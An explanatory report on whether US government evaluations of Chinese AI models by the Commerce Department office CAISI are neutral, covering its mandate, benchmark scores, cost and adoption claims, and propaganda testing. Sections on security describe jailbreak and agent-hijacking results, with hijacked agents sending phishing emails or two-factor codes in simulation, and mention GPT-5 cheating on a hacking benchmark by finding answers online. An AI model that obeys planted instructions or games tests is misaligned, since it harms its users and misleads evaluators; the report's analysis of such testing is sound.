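# Political influence and independence in US government evaluations of Chinese AI models

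## Who tests Chinese AI models for the US government, and why is their neutrality in doubt?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. Since September 2025 it has published evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and some of these evaluations compare Chinese AI with American AI. Companies and governments may rely on such comparisons when they choose a model, because few can run tests of this size themselves. The comparisons' neutrality is in doubt because the government that pays for them has declared that it wants American AI to dominate the world, and Chinese developers are the chief competition. The evaluations can still be accurate, so each report has to be judged separately.

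### One office, three names

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The idea that a US testing office should serve national advantage predates the present administration. In November 2024 the institute formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test AI for national security risks. The announcement, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, tied this work to maintaining American leadership in AI and keeping adversaries from misusing American inventions.

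In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), he acted under President Trump's direction and kept the office within NIST. He made the change by announcement, without a vote in Congress. Lutnick explained the removal of "Safety" from the name by saying that censorship and regulation had operated under the guise of national security for too long, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he had described the office he wanted as a place where someone could find out whether a model had been checked. "We're not going to regulate it," he added, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

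The office's third name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that agencies must now write "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The new term keeps the legal definition of AI. The White House says the old name makes the tools sound like mere copies of human thinking. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, so the name very probably changed in the two weeks after the order. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes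 confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. The reports on Chinese models came out under the name CAISI, which remains the clearer label for the office since June 2025.

The office has not had the power to regulate under any of these names. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, order a repair or stop a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its official duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards and leading unclassified evaluations. An executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026 did not change this. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that companies could still keep information about their latest models to themselves. The office is also small. It receives $10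 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), based on ABC News' figures.

This lack of power limits CAISI's testing of American models more than its testing of Chinese ones. Several of the Chinese models it has tested are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so CAISI can examine them closely without anyone's consent. When an American developer keeps a model on its own servers, CAISI can use the public service like any customer, but it relies on the developer's goodwill to test an unreleased version or one without the developer's filters. CAISI is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in the government.

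### What the White House told it to look for

The US government evaluates Chinese AI models under *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI.

One instruction requires CAISI to research frontier models (the most capable of their time) from the People's Republic of China and evaluate them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the instruction in full in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI is to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", so officials can withhold results.

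The other instruction is wider. In the summary that NIST gives in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must assess:

- how capable American and "adversary" AI systems are
- how widely AI from other countries is in use
- where the contest between countries over AI stands
- security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that may arise from using adversaries' systems

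ARI, an American advocacy group, highlights one use of this work, which is assessing foreign AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The AI Action Plan only recommends this work, but NIST treats the recommendations as directions. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommended actions in the plan.

The White House's propaganda instruction to CAISI specifies the country, the party and the kind of fault before anyone runs a test. The White House could have asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for political slant and state censorship, and to find out which were worst. As written, the instruction doesn't cover a model that repeats the official line of the US or any other government besides China's. The wider instruction covers both American and adversary systems on capabilities, but only adversary systems on hidden vulnerabilities and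 foreign influence. Calling a country an adversary is a foreign policy judgment that no test of a model could confirm. The instructions don't determine every result, though. NIST writes of "potential" vulnerabilities and the "possibility" of backdoors (hidden behavior that somebody could trigger later), so a test could find none. How strongly a Chinese model follows the party line also has to be measured.

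According to the NIST page, CAISI is also meant to represent US interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and to work with NIST staff to ensure US dominance of international standards. These duties are in tension with testing, because they make CAISI a promoter of the American products it compares with their rivals.

The government has reasons for singling out China. The instruction to test Chinese models for propaganda appears in a passage on free speech in the 2025 AI Action Plan, where the White House argues that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". On that view, a model with built-in Chinese censorship would impose a foreign state's speech controls on all its users, including those unaware of them. Lutnick made a security argument when he released the first DeepSeek report, calling reliance on foreign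 AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST added that the use of Chinese models was growing fast, which makes any fault in them matter more. The suspicion is also shared by both parties. In August 2026 Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI had reportedly *stopped* publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models, and he wanted more of this testing. That makes it hard to explain the mandate as purely partisan, but it doesn't rule out national bias, since members of both parties may favor the United States.

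CAISI's focus on Chinese models is not improper in itself, and its mandate supports claims about those models. Claims about how they compare with American models require an equally thorough search for problems in both. Similarly, a customs laboratory can test toys from a factory with a record of lead paint, and its readings may be accurate, but it can't conclude that other factories' toys are safer unless it tests those too, for lead and for anything else that might be wrong with them.

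The Action Plan gives some cause for worry about neutrality. The same list of actions that calls for testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points also directs NIST to delete references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the risks of AI. For American models, the list instead says the government should contract only with developers who ensure that their systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", but it does not call for CAISI to publish evaluations of whether they meet this condition.

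### Where politics can enter an evaluation

People often confuse politicization, independence and neutrality in this debate. An evaluation is politicized when political interests change its questions, its methods, what it reports or whether it is published. An evaluator is independent when rules on appointments, funding, methods and publication protect it from those interests. An evaluation is neutral when it applies the same questions, methods and wording to every model, regardless of country of origin.

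CAISI's loss of two directors between April and July 2026 is evidence of weak independence, which makes politicization more likely but does not prove it in any given report. An office without independence may do neutral work for years if nobody pressures it, and even a well-protected office may produce slanted work if its staff share their government's assumptions about who the adversary is. Political pressure need not always work against China. The critics in ABC News' account feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the American technology industry. An administration might also want to hold back a harsh report on a Chinese model during trade talks.

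Politics can enter at four stages, and they differ in how easily an outsider can catch it.

The mandate, which is public, largely determines which Chinese models are tested and for what. In a more ordinary case, Scale AI, an American company that builds AI tests, worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how models handle knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, the company's policy head, Max Fenkell, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). There is nothing sinister in that, but the government, as the customer, chose the subject before the experts wrote any questions.

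DualChem is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The evaluator chooses the benchmarks, the settings and the American model used as a reference, and each choice can widen or narrow the gap between models. If a model is open-weight and the benchmark is public, skeptics can repeat the test to check the score. Evaluators also have a good reason to keep some benchmarks private, or "held-out". As Fenkell pointed out, models learn widely distributed tests and then score well without being more capable. But held-out results are harder to judge because outsiders can't check the questions. CAISI used both public and held-out benchmarks in its first DeepSeek evaluation.

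That evaluation also measured resistance to jailbreaking and agent hijacking. Jailbreaking is wording a request so that a model complies with something it would normally refuse. Agent hijacking targets AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Both attacks are real risks for anyone who deploys a model. The results depend heavily on which attacks the tester tries and whether it tries the same ones on every model.

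The same scores can be presented under a dry title or a triumphant one. Someone also chooses which result comes first and what the commerce secretary says about it. Lutnick's statement about the first DeepSeek report, that "American AI dominates", is part of the presentation, whatever the scores were. An outsider can check this stage by comparing the announcement with the full report.

Officials can release, delay or shelve a finding. Publication is the hardest stage to check, because an unpublished report leaves nothing to compare. By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. But NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Such guidance doesn't rank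 models, and it carries much less political risk than a comparison between countries.

A boastful press release is not evidence that the scores it reports are wrong. Even if others reproduced the scores, that would not show that CAISI had asked fair questions or released all its answers.

### Published reports on Chinese models

NIST's published reports on Chinese models include:

- 30 September 2025: DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (NIST updated the page on 20 November 2025).
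- April 2026, the month of the testing: DeepSeek V4 Pro, in an evaluation on NIST's news list.
- After 16 June 2026, the day of the model's release: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in an assessment on NIST's page for the center.
- July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, in a preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities by CAISI and UK AISI, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats cite.

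## What did the first DeepSeek evaluation find, and how was it presented?

DeepSeek's models did worse than the best American ones on almost every test in CAISI's first published comparison, released on 30 September 2025. The scores are good evidence that the best American models were better at software and hacking tasks, and that DeepSeek's models failed far more often under jailbreaking and agent hijacking. The evidence for the claims about price and popularity in NIST's press release is weaker. Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is dangerous goes well beyond what the tests show, since DeepSeek was the only foreign developer whose models were tested.

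### The performance gap

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight. The other three American models are closed, so customers can use them only as a service. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, and 13 of them measured performance. The others included tests of security and of how often a model echoes Chinese Communist Party narratives. Some of the benchmarks were private, and CAISI had built those with academic institutions and other federal agencies, according to NIST.

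Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the evaluation. The evaluation was therefore already slightly out of date when it was published, but the absence of V3.2-Exp is no sign of bias, because testing takes time.

NIST's main performance result is that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. That percentage is a ratio: a model that solves 60 tasks solves 20% more than one that solves 50. CAISI printed scores for eight of the benchmarks in December 2025, when it set six of the seven models beside a newer one from Moonshot. The scores for V3.1 and three American models, in percent of tasks solved, were:

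| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | hacking-contest challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
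| GPQA | graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | contest mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | contest mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The American models had a very large lead in hacking. GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, and Opus 4 solved 82% more on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 led by 22% and GPT-5 by 15%, so "the best U.S. model" varies by benchmark. On general knowledge, V3.1 was about one percentage point behind.

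GPT-5 accounts for much of the American models' lead. DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science questions and in both mathematics contests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only downloadable American model in the group, on six of the eight benchmarks. On performance alone, anyone who wanted to run a model on their own machines in September 2025 had good reason to choose DeepSeek over gpt-oss for most tasks other than hacking.

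Lambert and Brand (2025), two specialists in open models, disputed one of these numbers in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*. They found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on three knowledge tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, were close to the company's own, but that CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified were "off by a wide margin".

The kind of test probably explains much of this discrepancy. On a knowledge test, a model only has to answer questions. To fix a bug, it has to work as an agent, opening files and running commands through software supplied by the tester, with a limit on how much text it can process. A clumsy setup or a tight limit lowers the score. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI itself noticed the discrepancy, attributed it to chance and to differences in agent setups, text limits, tools and datasets,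 and warned readers to be wary of developers' own figures.

A developer has good reason to report its model's best run, while a tester who wants a fair comparison has to give every model the same conditions. But the same conditions may suit one model better than another. V3.1 is only 12 percentage points behind Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, so if the setup understated its score by "a wide margin", that could account for much of the gap, unless the setup held the American models back just as much. The gaps on the hacking tests are more than twice as wide and would be harder to explain this way. In its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI reproduced one of the company's scores to rule out configuration errors and compared its results with DeepSeek's.

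### The 35% saving

CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on the 13 performance benchmarks. NIST didn't name the model in its press release, but it was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

CAISI sensibly counted the full cost of finishing the tasks, including retries and tool use (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), because a model with a low list price can still be expensive if it needs many attempts. Choosing a small American model is also defensible, since a cost comparison is only meaningful between models that perform about equally well. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI gave this reason in the technical report and acknowledged the limits of the pairing.

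The result therefore shows that at least one American model did similar work for less money. It does not show whether American models were cheaper in general, or how GPT-5 or Opus 4 compared on price. NIST nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", in the plural, and opened its release by saying that DeepSeek's models lag in performance, cost, security and adoption. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had the highest scores and GPT-5-mini had the low cost, but a reader could easily conclude that the same American models led on both.

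The finding became less precise as others repeated it. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models as a group cost around 35% less to run. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, wrote that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. That is a different claim, because if GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5-mini.

DeepSeek V3.1 also has no single price, because it is an open-weight model. Any company may host it and charge what it likes, and some users run it on their own hardware. Ticong reports an average response time of 1.7 seconds for DeepSeek and 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, but response time depends partly on the computers that serve the model. The American price advantage did not last either. In 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

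### Jailbreaking and hijacking

The evaluation's most striking results were on security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong adds that the jailbreak prompts were public, which makes the test easier to repeat but may also have let American developers train their models to resist them. The 8% therefore applies only to this technique and could be higher with a new one.

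CAISI tested for agent hijacking with AgentDojo, an open-source framework by researchers at ETH Zurich, using a method it had explained in an earlier post. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking), each with tools that an agent can use. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job in one of them and checks whether it carries out a planted instruction.

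Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. The underlying rates don't look trivial, though the ratio alone doesn't show this. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails at a rate of 48%, compared with zero for the leading American model.

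CAISI based both headline figures on R1-0528, which it judged DeepSeek's most secure model. This choice favored DeepSeek, since R1 or V3.1 would have looked worse.

CAISI's comparison of closed American services with open-weight DeepSeek models may have worked against DeepSeek. CAISI presumably tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 through their developers' services, where filters around the model may also block requests. An open-weight model that the tester runs has only the refusals trained into it, unless the tester adds filters. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, but that can't be right for these three, because their developers don't release the weights.

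Whether that is unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. The comparison is useful to a business choosing between GPT-5 as a service and a bare copy of R1-0528, because the business will face this difference. Someone who wants to know whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully needs to compare R1-0528 with gpt-oss, which is also open. NIST's release doesn't allow that because it gives a single figure for the American models. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, has called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he cites no test, and Ticong's range of 5 to 12% for American models would contradict him if it covers gpt-oss.

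The 94% figure also matters more to some users than to others. Writing about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, CAISI itself said that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. So a determined criminal can strip the refusals from gpt-oss too. Resistance to jailbreaking is most valuable to a company that offers a public chatbot and doesn't want customers to misuse it. Hijacking is a danger to any user who gives an agent access to email or files.

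Two outside tests from 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* and *Beyond Direct Access*, cover later models and use other attacks, and their results for DeepSeek are mixed. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale broke the rules 45% of the time under jailbreaks and 12% of the time with no attack, which fits CAISI's picture of weak safety training. But DeepSeek-V3.2 failed only about 10% of the time under the same jailbreaks. The weakness varies a great deal between DeepSeek's models, so the 94% can't be assumed to hold for one that CAISI didn't test.

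An outside test of agent hijacking was less favorable to the American model. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes attacks on the resources an agent uses, with the same agent software and tools for every model. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 84.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 82.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, another Chinese model. These results show that an American model can lose its advantage when the attack changes, but they don't show that CAISI's 2025 figures were wrong, because AgentDojo uses different attacks. Similarly, attackers in CAISI's own earlier tests often hijacked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AgentDojo's results had placed among the most resistant models.

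There is also a hint from China that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which according to Ticong they present as far more resistant to them. They would have had little reason to make it if the original had been hard to jailbreak.

### Popularity as a finding

NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, but the only adoption figure in its release was a nearly 1,000% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, that month, so a steep rise from a low starting point was to be expected.

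Other figures make the claim of a lag harder to defend, at least for open models. Ticong reports from the evaluation that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese open-weight models more broadly. According to The Decoder, it attributes 17.1% of downloads on the platform Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American developers.

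American AI may still have been far ahead in total use, because most people who use GPT-5 do so through OpenAI's own products. Download counts can't show whether it was, since nobody can download GPT-5. They also show little about how a model is used once downloaded. It may end up in a hospital's software or sit unused on a student's laptop, which is one reason Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to study how people deploy these models.

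CAISI had a legitimate reason to count downloads, since its assignment under the AI Action Plan included looking at adoption. But popularity is neither a fault nor a merit of a model. NIST listed adoption alongside performance and security, which made market share look like a test result and, in a contest between American and Chinese companies, sounds like marketing.

### Hartford's attack and the case for the report

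The harshest criticism came from Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford openly builds models with the refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument.

Hartford's best point is the distinction between using DeepSeek's app and running its models elsewhere. The app sends users' words to servers in China, but people who download the weights and run them at home send nothing to DeepSeek. They can also use a copy hosted by a company they trust. In its release, NIST warned of a national security risk and counted downloads without explaining which risks apply to which kind of use. NIST didn't allege backdoors or spying in the weights, and Hartford says the report contains no evidence of either.

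Hartford goes too far, though, when he treats a local copy as safe because it never contacts DeepSeek. A hijacked agent can send a user's passwords to a criminal from the user's own computer, even if DeepSeek never sees them. This is the danger CAISI measured. Hartford also attributes the jailbreaking result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the model any harder to jailbreak.

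Some of his other complaints are weaker. He objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. Including them would have helped to separate the effects of openness from those of Chinese origin, but CAISI did include the open American model gpt-oss. He also wanted a comparison with early American models like GPT-3, which people were no longer choosing in 2025. His objection to private benchmarks is fair, but some of the widest gaps don't depend on them, since SWE-bench Verified is public and so are solutions to some of Cybench's challenges.

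The best defense of the report is that outsiders can check much of it, since the DeepSeek models and several of the benchmarks are public. When Lambert and Brand compared CAISI's knowledge scores with DeepSeek's own, the two agreed, which one would not expect if CAISI were trying to make DeepSeek look bad. The report also includes many scores on which V3.1 beats an American model.

CAISI has also published findings that reflect badly on an American developer, which staff trying to make American models look good would have had no reason to do. In a separate study of how agents cheat on tests, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528.

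### From the technical report to Lutnick's statement

The technical report is the most cautious of the government's three accounts. In passages that MeriTalk quotes, CAISI wrote that including a model in the report did not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general". It added that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and it called the results preliminary. The statement about superiority is probably routine wording from an agency that avoids endorsing products, but it is odd in a report with pages of scores that rank models on specific tasks. CAISI's staff also wrote that growing use of the models "may pose a risk" to national security, so the politicians didn't invent that concern, although CAISI had presented it as a possibility.

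NIST's press release leaves out the limitations and the warning that the results were preliminary. It presents a result about GPT-5-mini as one about comparable American models, and it adds a claim about a lag in adoption. Its other measured figures are specific, and most are attributed to a named DeepSeek model.

Near the top of the same release, Lutnick says that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is a fair description of the hacking scores but not of the knowledge scores. It also credits American AI as a whole with a lead that belongs mostly to GPT-5. Lutnick was more exact in a post on X that Tom's Hardware quotes, writing that DeepSeek lags "especially in cyber and software engineering".

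He then said that the weakness "isn't just technical" and shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. The hijacking results support a warning against giving DeepSeek's models control of an email account without further protection, but not a warning about foreign AI in general, because the only foreign models CAISI tested came from one Chinese company. "Shortsighted" is a judgment about depending on other countries in the long run. There may be good arguments for it, but the evaluation's benchmarks provide no evidence about it.

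On X, Lutnick added that it is risky to let adversaries "control AI". That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's app, which the company runs and can change at any time, but it applies poorly to downloaded weights, because DeepSeek can't alter or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Lutnick had made this distinction himself in March 2025. He said he didn't want Chinese AI apps or websites in America, but that DeepSeek's model was open source and he wanted American companies and students "to be able to download it and build on it", Benzinga reported. His public statement in September didn't include this distinction, although anybody could download the models that CAISI had tested.

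Before the evaluation, at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Lutnick had accused DeepSeek of getting around American controls on chip exports and promised a strong response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). The official who presented the results to the public was therefore already an opponent of the company that did worst in them, though this doesn't show that he influenced any score.

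Others in Washington quickly made use of the report. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models, which he compared to "Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The proposed ban is much narrower than Lutnick's warning. The hijacking results give it some support, and so does the fact that DeepSeek's app was already sending users' words to China before CAISI's tests.

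## Can a government test for a rival's propaganda neutrally?

DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions more often than American models do. CAISI reported this in September 2025, and university researchers and private companies have found much the same with their own questions. A government can therefore measure a rival's propaganda and correctly find which models repeat it more often. CAISI's test is neutral in that Chinese and American models answered the same questions. But all the questions were about China, so the test can't show whether American models repeat the US government's positions.

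### How CAISI scores an answer

Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI built the test itself because there was no standard one for Communist Party censorship. According to Daily Security Review, the test had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which the models answered in their own words in English and Chinese.

The questions come with "narrative flags", which mark Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that an answer might contain. A person or another AI model then has to judge which of those points each answer agrees with. The CCP alignment score is the average percentage of talking points that a model agrees with per question. For example, if a test has two questions with four talking points each, a model that agrees with one point on the first question and none on the second gets 25% and 0%, so its score is 12.5%. Models can get the same score by agreeing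 with a few talking points in many answers or with all of them in a few answers.

In its press release, NIST called the narratives "inaccurate and misleading". It didn't name the people who wrote the questions, chose the narratives, judged them misleading or graded the answers.

The State Department may have been involved in CAISI's evaluation. In July 2025, State and Commerce officials were already asking DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 standard lists of questions, according to a memo described in *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer followed Beijing's talking points. One State Department official said the government might publish the results to warn people about bias in Chinese AI. That is an advocate's reason for running a test,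 and diplomats who work to counter Beijing's messages are not neutral judges of which ones mislead. But there is no proof that CAISI used the same questions.

It matters who the judges were, because "inaccurate" and "misleading" are different standards. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that DeepSeek once claimed the United States had acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty over Taiwan, a claim anyone can check and find false. When officials asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, DeepSeek's model praised Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony". That answer contains no false date or number, but it misleads by leaving out the killings, and most people outside China would accept this judgment too. A boast about how many people have escaped poverty under the party would be harder to judge. It is largely true but also a favorite talking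 point, so a grader who counted it against a model would be penalizing an accurate statement.

The score may also be misleading when a model refuses to answer. CAISI labels its results as a measure of censorship, but a model that refuses every question agrees with no talking points. Unless the graders treat refusals separately, the most heavily censored model could get the lowest score.

### How 5% and 12% became "four times as many"

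NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American reference models did. The underlying rates are low. Ticong gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2 to 3% for the American models.

V3.1's 12% rate in Chinese is four to six times the American rate of 2% to 3%, but its 5% rate in English is only about 1.7 to 2.5 times as high. V3.1 therefore matches NIST's "four times" only in Chinese. However, NIST's sentence covers all three DeepSeek models, and V3.1 was not the worst of them, so an average across models and languages could also be four times the American rate.

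The same results can be correctly described either as a ratio or as a gap of two or three percentage points in English and nine or ten in Chinese. A ratio is useful for comparing developers, but it doesn't show how often a user would run into propaganda, and NIST's release included only the ratio. Axios then reported four times as many misleading "responses", although the count was of talking points rather than answers.

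Even the percentages overstate what most users would see, because CAISI asked only about politically sensitive subjects. Carl Franzen, the executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that a company's chatbot is more likely to be asked "Where is my order?" than a question about Taiwan. A school or a newsroom would have more reason to worry about how a model answers political questions.

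### Kimi K2 Thinking and a longer list of questions

CAISI published its next alignment scores in December 2025, in an evaluation of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI compared Kimi with GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and two DeepSeek models, and added Spanish and Arabic to the languages it tested.

Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A company in Mexico and a newspaper for Chinese readers in Malaysia would draw opposite conclusions from these results. CAISI's key findings included both the bad result in Chinese and the conclusion that Kimi was "relatively uncensored in English, Spanish, and Arabic." Lutnick did not issue a statement with the evaluation.

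CAISI added questions and narrative flags between testing V3.1 and Kimi, and it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Chinese propaganda doubled. An answer that agrees with two talking points out of ten scores 20%. If the testers add ten more points that the answer doesn't touch, the same answer scores 10%. Adding questions on which Chinese models follow the party closely would instead raise the scores. Only scores from the same version of the test can be compared, and the December chart did not include V3.1.

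### The rules that Chinese developers must follow

Chinese law requires what CAISI was looking for. Rules from 2023 oblige generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as ChinaFile explains. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the rules also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. A company must enter a model in a central registry and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public.

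ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes the two ways developers comply. They train the model further until its answers fit the official line, and they add a keyword filter that makes users start again when a forbidden term comes up. People who download an open-weight model get the training but not the filter.

Researchers disagree about how much of the slant comes from training, at least for R1. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked several models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers departed from the others'. DeepSeek's R1 stood out in all ten categories, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. That would suggest DeepSeek's own service caused the difference. But according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, researchers in another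 study ran R1 locally and found censorship in its weights. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights itself. If so, CAISI's score reflects DeepSeek's training, and people who use the company's app may encounter more censorship than the score suggests.

It is also unclear how much of this slant passes into products that other companies build on Chinese models, the route that most worries the US government. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports tests in which developers struggled to remove the slant. But when the American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, expecting it to pick up some of the censorship, the results undercut Washington's concern, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

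### What testers outside the US government found

The broadest comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions about China in five language versions, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. Some questions were factual and others asked for opinions or moral judgments. The company gave each model a score between −1 and +1 for its "pro-China lean".

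Ozerov defines a pro-China lean more broadly than CAISI does. He counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government favorably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a moral question. He does not claim that every such answer is false. His standard is openly political, which is more transparent than calling a narrative misleading without saying who decided that.

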